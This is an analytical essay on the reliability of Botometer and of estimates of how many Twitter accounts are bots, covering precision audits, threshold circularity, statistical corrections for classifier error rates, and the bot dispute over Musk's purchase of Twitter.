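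A human judge may also have little evidence to work with. In an article that Freie Universität Berlin published in April 2019, Klinger describes passive bots, whose only purpose is to inflate the number of followers or likes. A bought follower with one bland tweet looks like a person who tried Twitter and gave up, so "unknown" might have been a fairer label than "human" for some of the accounts. But Keller and Klinger had no better grounds for counting such accounts as bots. Even if every account with a single tweet had been a bought follower, Botometer's precision in the party sample would have been only a little over 20%.

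The finding of very low precision in these two audits is therefore well supported. Gallwitz and Kreil's broader claim, that they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot, depends partly on how such a bot is defined. Gallwitz (2020) had already called the idea of such bots a conspiracy theory in *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“*, a written statement from February 2020. Gallwitz also required such a bot to interact automatically with users, which makes examples harder to find and excluded a network of about 70 fake accounts that praised homeopathy, possibly with some automation.

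Gallwitz also argued that the chatbots of the time were far from able to hold a meaningful political discussion. Language models can now do this. The two samples included only accounts that Botometer had flagged, so they left out any bots it had missed and could not show that Twitter had no malicious bots, even in 2019.

### The reply by Cresci and colleagues

*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* first circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Social Science Computer Review* in September 2025. In it, Cresci and colleagues accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of changing their criteria within the same study without disclosing any rules for labelling. They say the pair labelled news feeds and cross-posting accounts as human, and left suspended accounts out of one analysis but treated them as human in another.

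The complaint about news feeds barely applies to the two samples, because Gallwitz and Kreil counted the automated feeds they found in the vaccine data as bots. The complaint about cross-posting does apply to the party sample, in which they name two accounts that cross-posted and mention six that tweeted through games. Counting all eight as bots would raise the precision from zero to 7%.

Their estimate that Dunn and colleagues had miscounted about 190,000 people as bots also depends on how they treated missing accounts. They set the 11 deleted accounts aside and applied the proportion of humans among the rest to the whole list. If the deleted accounts were all bots, the estimate would be about 174,000.

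These corrections are far too small to validate Botometer's results. For even half of the flagged accounts to be bots, Gallwitz and Kreil would have to be wrong about 55 of the 109 party followers. In the vaccine sample, all 11 deleted accounts would have to be bots, and they would also have to be wrong about 50 of the 116 accounts they called human. Still, the lack of published labelling rules is a weakness, especially because Gallwitz had publicly dismissed social bots before the paper appeared. Cresci and colleagues recommend using several independent annotators who follow the same public rules. The results from He's and Poddar's teams make bias a less likely explanation for the findings, since both teams had wanted to use Botometer rather than discredit it.

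Cresci and colleagues also dispute the claim that nobody had systematically evaluated bot detection in real conditions before, citing the many tests on public datasets. Gallwitz and Kreil claimed only that they knew of no earlier systematic evaluation on accounts that a real study would count as bots, and a test on accounts with known labels is no substitute for that.

The reply is strongest against the conclusion that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed". Gallwitz and Kreil audited two uses of one detector. They did not test methods that look for groups of accounts acting together, and the 65% in Bruns's account shows that their result does not apply to every use of Botometer. Researchers in the field had also published their own warnings. Cresci and colleagues cite *Bot, or not?*, a 2021 comparison of three detection methods, as a warning that different detectors give inconsistent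 results. Keller and Klinger were among its authors.

The two sides recommend similar practices. Gallwitz and Kreil want readers to ignore any claim about the prevalence or influence of bots that comes without a list of accounts. Cresci and colleagues ask researchers to always check a subset of Botometer's classifications by hand, and to share the accounts and scores where privacy allows.

Cresci and colleagues argue that bot research is useful by listing cases in which platforms acted against accounts that researchers had identified. Platforms used one detector from 2014 to remove large numbers of malicious accounts. Other removals followed the work of Ferrara and of Yang and Menczer, and studies of cryptocurrency and stock manipulation matched removals that platforms had made independently. These cases are evidence against the claim that malicious bots are imaginary, but they do not validate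 the bot counts in studies that relied on Botometer's scores. Botometer missed almost all of the fox8 network that Yang and Menczer found.

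## Estimating how many accounts are bots

Most researchers who used Botometer wanted to estimate the percentage of bots in a group of accounts, not to classify particular accounts. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, these researchers scored the accounts that followed a party or used a hashtag, and headlines then presented the share that scored above the researchers' threshold as the share of bots among the people in a debate.

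The threshold varied from study to study. Yang and colleagues report that 0.5 is the most common choice, though some researchers used 0.7 or 0.8. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser report that Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, used 0.43 in 2018, Keller and Klinger used 0.76, and Zhang and colleagues used a complete automation probability (CAP) of 0.25. In *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024), a study of Twitter discussions about Extinction Rebellion, the researchers chose 0.65 and 0.5 based on earlier studies.

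The percentages also measure different things. Pew's headline figure of 66% was the share of tweeted links to popular websites that suspected bots had posted, not the share of accounts that were bots. Ferrara quotes Pew's finding that the 500 most active suspected bots posted 22% of the links to popular news sites. When so few accounts post so many of the links, misclassifying a handful of very active people as bots can change the result, and He's team found that Botometer tended to flag such people.

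### The circularity argument

Gallwitz and Kreil argue that choosing a threshold amounts to assuming the share of bots that the study sets out to measure. They start from Bayes' decision rule, which minimises the number of classification errors. Under this rule, a classifier should call an account with features *x* a bot only if

P(bot) × P(*x* | bot) > (1 − P(bot)) × P(*x* | human).

Here P(bot) is the base rate, and the other two terms are how common the features are among bots and among humans. If half of all accounts are bots, the features need only be more common among bots than among humans. If 15% are bots, they must be more than 5.7 times as common.

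The scores in version 3 are calibrated on the assumption that about half of all accounts are bots, so a score of S means that the features are S/(1 − S) times as common among bots as among humans. Putting that ratio into the rule gives a best threshold of 1 − P(bot). A threshold of 0.5 suits a population in which half the accounts are bots, and 0.85 suits one with 15%. On this scale, Pew's 0.43 would suit a population with 57% bots, and Keller and Klinger's 0.76 one with 24%. Both studies date from version 2, which did not calibrate its scores, so these two figures are only illustrations.

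A lower threshold counts more accounts as bots, so researchers will tend to choose a threshold that finds as many or as few bots as they expected. Gallwitz and Kreil call this "a textbook example of circular reasoning".

The argument is right about uncorrected counts, but it exaggerates how much the threshold determines the result. At the same threshold of 0.5, Botometer flagged 67% of the German party followers and under 4% of the accounts in the vaccine study, so the data matter too. Gallwitz and Kreil also claim that a count is reliable only if the feature distributions of bots and humans barely overlap. That is true of a simple count, but a researcher who knows the classifier's false positive and false negative rates can correct for the overlap.

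### Correcting the count

Suppose that a study scores 100,000 accounts, and that Botometer has a recall of 20% and a false positive rate of about 2.5%. These rates follow from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's overall result for version 3 at a threshold of 0.76. The share that the study reports then depends on the true share as follows:

| True share of bots | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Reported share | Humans among flagged accounts |
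|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2,453 | 2.5% | 100% |
| 1% | 200 | 2,428 | 2.6% | 92% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 2,330 | 3.3% | 70% |
| 15% | 3,000 | 2,085 | 5.1% | 41% |
| 30% | 6,000 | 1,717 | 7.7% | 22% |

The study overestimates the share of bots when they are rare and underestimates it when they are common. Its estimate is right only if about 3% of accounts are bots, because the number of humans it wrongly flags then equals the number of bots it misses. It also understates differences between debates. If 15% of accounts in one debate are bots and 1% in another, the reported share is only twice as high in the first.

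Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

For a reported share of 5.1%, the formula gives (5.1 − 2.5) / (20 − 2.5), or about 15%. It doesn't assume a base rate, so in principle the circularity argument doesn't apply to it.

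Correcting the reported share of bots for error rates works only if researchers measured those rates in the population they are studying. If the false positive rate were 4% instead of 2.5%, a reported share of 5.1% would mean that about 7% of accounts were bots. If the rate were 1%, it would mean about 22%. Version 3's false positive rate ranged from 0.4% to 35.9% across Gallwitz and Kreil's lists, so using a rate from another group of users could produce almost any estimate.

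Measuring the rates means checking accounts by hand on both sides of the threshold. He's team did this with their random sample from the mask debate. Because they found no bots, the reported share and the false positive rate were both 5.8%, so the corrected share is zero, whatever the recall. But the team could have read that answer directly from its hand check. Once researchers have labelled a random sample, they already have an estimate of the share of bots, and Botometer's scores can only help to make it more precise. (With 500 accounts and no bots, the true share could still be as high as 0.6%.)

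### Where the 15% comes from

The CAP's 15% base rate comes from *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017), which estimated that between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots.

The researchers monitored about a tenth of all public tweets for three months starting in October 2015. They kept English-language accounts that had posted at least 200 tweets in total and at least 90 during those months, which left about 14 million accounts. These criteria excluded people who used Twitter mainly to read, so the estimate did not apply to all Twitter users.

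They then drew 3,000 of these accounts, 300 from each tenth of the bot score range, and labelled them by hand with the help of four volunteers. The annotators had examples to follow but no precise rules, and pairs of them agreed on 75% of the accounts they both checked. For each of several models, the team chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on labelled accounts and counted how many of the 14 million accounts scored above it. The share was 9% with a model trained only on older bots caught with decoy accounts, and up to 15% with one trained only on the new labels. The range of 9% to 15% therefore reflects the choice of training data and is not a margin of error.

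Gallwitz and Kreil object that the 15% estimate came from an earlier version of Botometer and that nobody manually verified it. Varol and colleagues did manually check 3,000 accounts and used them to set thresholds, but they did not correct the final count for classification errors. On their labelled data, they measured a false positive rate of 15% and a false negative rate of 11%. A classifier with those rates would flag 15% of accounts on a platform with no bots.

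The labelled accounts included far more borderline cases than Twitter does, so the false positive rate was probably lower among ordinary users than in the sample. Varol and colleagues also weighted their results to match the 14 million accounts, and found that the original model classified 86% of accounts correctly. It therefore misclassified 14%, about the same as the highest estimate of the share that were bots. The estimate could still be right if the number of humans wrongly flagged roughly equalled the number of bots missed, but they did not test this. They called even 15% conservative, because the most sophisticated bots might have fooled the annotators.

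Ferrara's survey compares this estimate with several others and concludes that 9% to 21% of Twitter accounts engage in spam, with an average of about 12.5%. Ferrara considers the estimates reliable because most of the studies report accuracy above 80%. But accuracy above 80% is weak evidence of reliability when bots are rare. If 12.5% of accounts are bots, labeling every account human would be 87.5% accurate.

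The studies also looked at different groups of accounts. The 21% describes accounts that discussed the 2018 US midterm elections, and another figure, 18%, describes accounts involved in the "MacronLeaks" campaign before the 2017 French election. Neither group is a sample of Twitter as a whole. The survey's table also lists the midterms study's accuracy as 99.4%. In the passage Ferrara quotes from that study, however, Twitter had suspended 99.4% of the accounts without a Botometer score, which doesn't measure how accurately Botometer classified the rest.

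### OSoMe's advice on using scores

Yang and colleagues advise researchers to choose a threshold using hand-labelled accounts and to decide which kind of error matters more to them. Those who cannot label accounts can only try several thresholds.

The tutorial's comparison of cryptocurrency and Apple tweets shows the limits of that last option. The ranking reversed when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.7 because many cryptocurrency scores were around 0.6, while more Apple scores were close to 1. Yang and colleagues concluded that the cryptocurrency discussions showed more automated activity, but the Apple discussion contained more highly automated accounts.

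This describes the scores reasonably well, but it may not describe the accounts, because the demonstration included no manual check and false positives could have produced either pattern. Repeated posts can also distort the result. One bot-like account that had sent the same promotional message to many users caused a visible spike in the cryptocurrency scores.

Trying several thresholds works better for detecting changes over time than for estimating how many accounts are bots. *Brexit and bots* (2021), a study of a UK election campaign, used a CAP threshold from earlier work that labelled about 7% of users as bots. It also tried thresholds that labelled from 1% to 10%, and found a relative increase in bots at every one. The 7% is still not evidence of how many bots there were. The increase is harder to dismiss, because a constant false positive rate would not produce one. However, an influx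 of people whom Botometer tends to misclassify could.

Comparing the distributions of Botometer scores between groups avoids the need for a threshold. However, the distributions can differ even when the groups have the same share of bots, so a baseline is useful only if its humans and bots resemble those in the group under study. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser suggest treating Botometer like a second human coder. Researchers would label a substantial sample of accounts themselves and report how far the tool agrees with them beyond chance.

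Yang and colleagues also ask people not to use Botometer scores to attack others. They had noticed users calling their opponents bots and citing Botometer as proof. They point out that any classifier can mislabel an individual account, and that automated accounts aren't necessarily deceptive or malicious.

### Musk, Twitter and the 5%

Botometer's best-known use to count bots was in the lawsuit over Elon Musk's agreement to buy Twitter. Musk agreed in April 2022 to pay $44 billion for the company. In July he tried to withdraw, accusing Twitter of miscounting false and spam accounts, and Twitter sued to enforce the agreement.

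The dispute centred on Twitter's estimate, in its annual report, that false or spam accounts made up "fewer than 5% of our mDAU", or monetizable daily active users. Twitter warned in the same report that the real number could be higher. In its court reply, Twitter (2022) said that human reviewers had checked about 100 randomly selected accounts a day, or roughly 9,000 a quarter, using private as well as public data.

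In *Defendants' Verified Counterclaims* (2022), Musk and two holding companies called a sample of 100 accounts a day meagre. Twitter correctly replied that a sample's reliability depends little on what fraction of the population it covers. Over 90 days, the sample would reach 9,000 accounts, and if the true share of bots were 5%, the random error would be about half a percentage point either way. But a larger sample would not help if the reviewers misjudged the accounts, and outsiders could not check their judgements.

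Using a "publicly available machine learning algorithm", Musk's experts estimated that in early July a third of "visible accounts", those that publicly tweet, retweet or like, may have been false or spam. Visible accounts made up about 30% of mDAU, so even if all the others were genuine, false or spam accounts would be about 10% of the total, twice Twitter's figure. Musk's side called this "a conservative floor", but 10% would be a minimum only if every account in that third really was false or spam. Twitter replied that the tool had labelled Musk's own account a likely bot.

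Musk's side had used Botometer, and Kai-Cheng Yang, who maintained the tool, objected in interviews collected in Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*. Yang told the BBC that the figure of a third "doesn't mean anything", because Musk's side had not disclosed its threshold and could have obtained any result by changing it. Yang told Yahoo Finance that spam accounts and bots overlap but are not the same, and doubted that the 2017 estimate of 9% to 15% was still accurate, since both Botometer and Twitter had changed. These objections also apply to many published studies, which had done little more than disclose their threshold. Disclosure lets others repeat a count but does not make the count correct.

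Twitter's 5% figure and a Botometer count measure different things. Some spam accounts are run by people who post advertisements by hand, and some bots are not spam, such as an account that automatically posts earthquake alerts. In *How many bots are on Twitter?*, Yang and Menczer (2022) add a third category, fake accounts, which impersonate people and may or may not use software. They understood Twitter's figure to include fake accounts, spammers and malicious bots together.

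The two figures are also shares of different populations. Twitter's mDAU covers accounts that log in through its website, apps that can show advertisements, or paid products. It includes people who only read, but presumably excludes bots that post only through the programming interface. Botometer can score only accounts that have tweeted. If 5% of mDAU were spam, and all of it came from the 30% of accounts that were visible, almost 17% of visible accounts would be spam. Someone who studied only visible accounts could therefore report a figure more than three times Twitter's without contradicting it.

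Yang and Menczer thought the argument focused on the wrong question. In their view, whether the overall share is 5% or 20% matters little to an individual user, because automated activity varies so much between topics, and neither figure measures how much harm the accounts do.

Musk completed the purchase in October 2022. In March 2026, a jury found that he had broken a securities rule against misleading statements that push down a share price, DW reports. Musk still maintained in court that Twitter's leaders had lied about the number of bots. The jurors had to decide whether his statements had misled shareholders, not how many bots Twitter had.

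### Later estimates

The dispute prompted new estimates of how many Twitter accounts are bots. In *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?*, Varol (2022) applied BotometerLite, which uses only profile data, to accounts in an archive of tweets. Among accounts that still existed, 8.6% were likely bots. Another 11.3% of the accounts in the archive were missing because Twitter had suspended them or their users had deleted them. Using every account's profile from the time of its tweet raised the estimate to 16.5%, and assuming that all the missing accounts were bots raised it to about 20%.

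Varol shows that the treatment of missing accounts alone can double the estimate. He suggests that Twitter's figure is lower because mDAU includes people who read without posting. All three estimates rely on BotometerLite's classifications without correcting for false positives, so their broad agreement with the 2017 range does not independently confirm it.

In *BotPercent*, Tan, Feng and colleagues (2023) presented a system for estimating the percentage of bots in a community. They argued that detectors designed to judge individual accounts estimate totals poorly because their scores do not match true probabilities. Their system combines several kinds of detector, trained on nine public datasets with about 1.2 million users, and adjusts each detector's confidence using accounts held back from training. They tested it on ten communities of 10,000 accounts, half of them bots, and its estimates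 came closer to 50% than those of Botometer and seven other detectors. Its estimates also stayed close to the true share of bots when they varied that share from 10% to 90%.

This test is more relevant than an AUC because it checks the estimated total. But the test communities came from TwiBot-22, which also supplied some of the training data, so the test does not show how well the system would count unfamiliar bots. The system also still uses a threshold to classify each account as a bot or a human before counting. Averaging the adjusted probabilities would have made the threshold unnecessary.

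Tan and colleagues then applied the system to live discussions and estimated that bots carried out about 8% to 14% of the interactions with Musk's November 2022 poll on reinstating Donald Trump's account. Bots were more common among accounts replying to cryptocurrency celebrities than among those replying to other celebrities. This variation is another reason not to apply a single base rate of 15% to every sample.

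None of these figures describes X today. In the 2025 version of their reply to the critics, Cresci and colleagues wrote that researchers still largely do not know how many bots are on social media platforms or what types they are.
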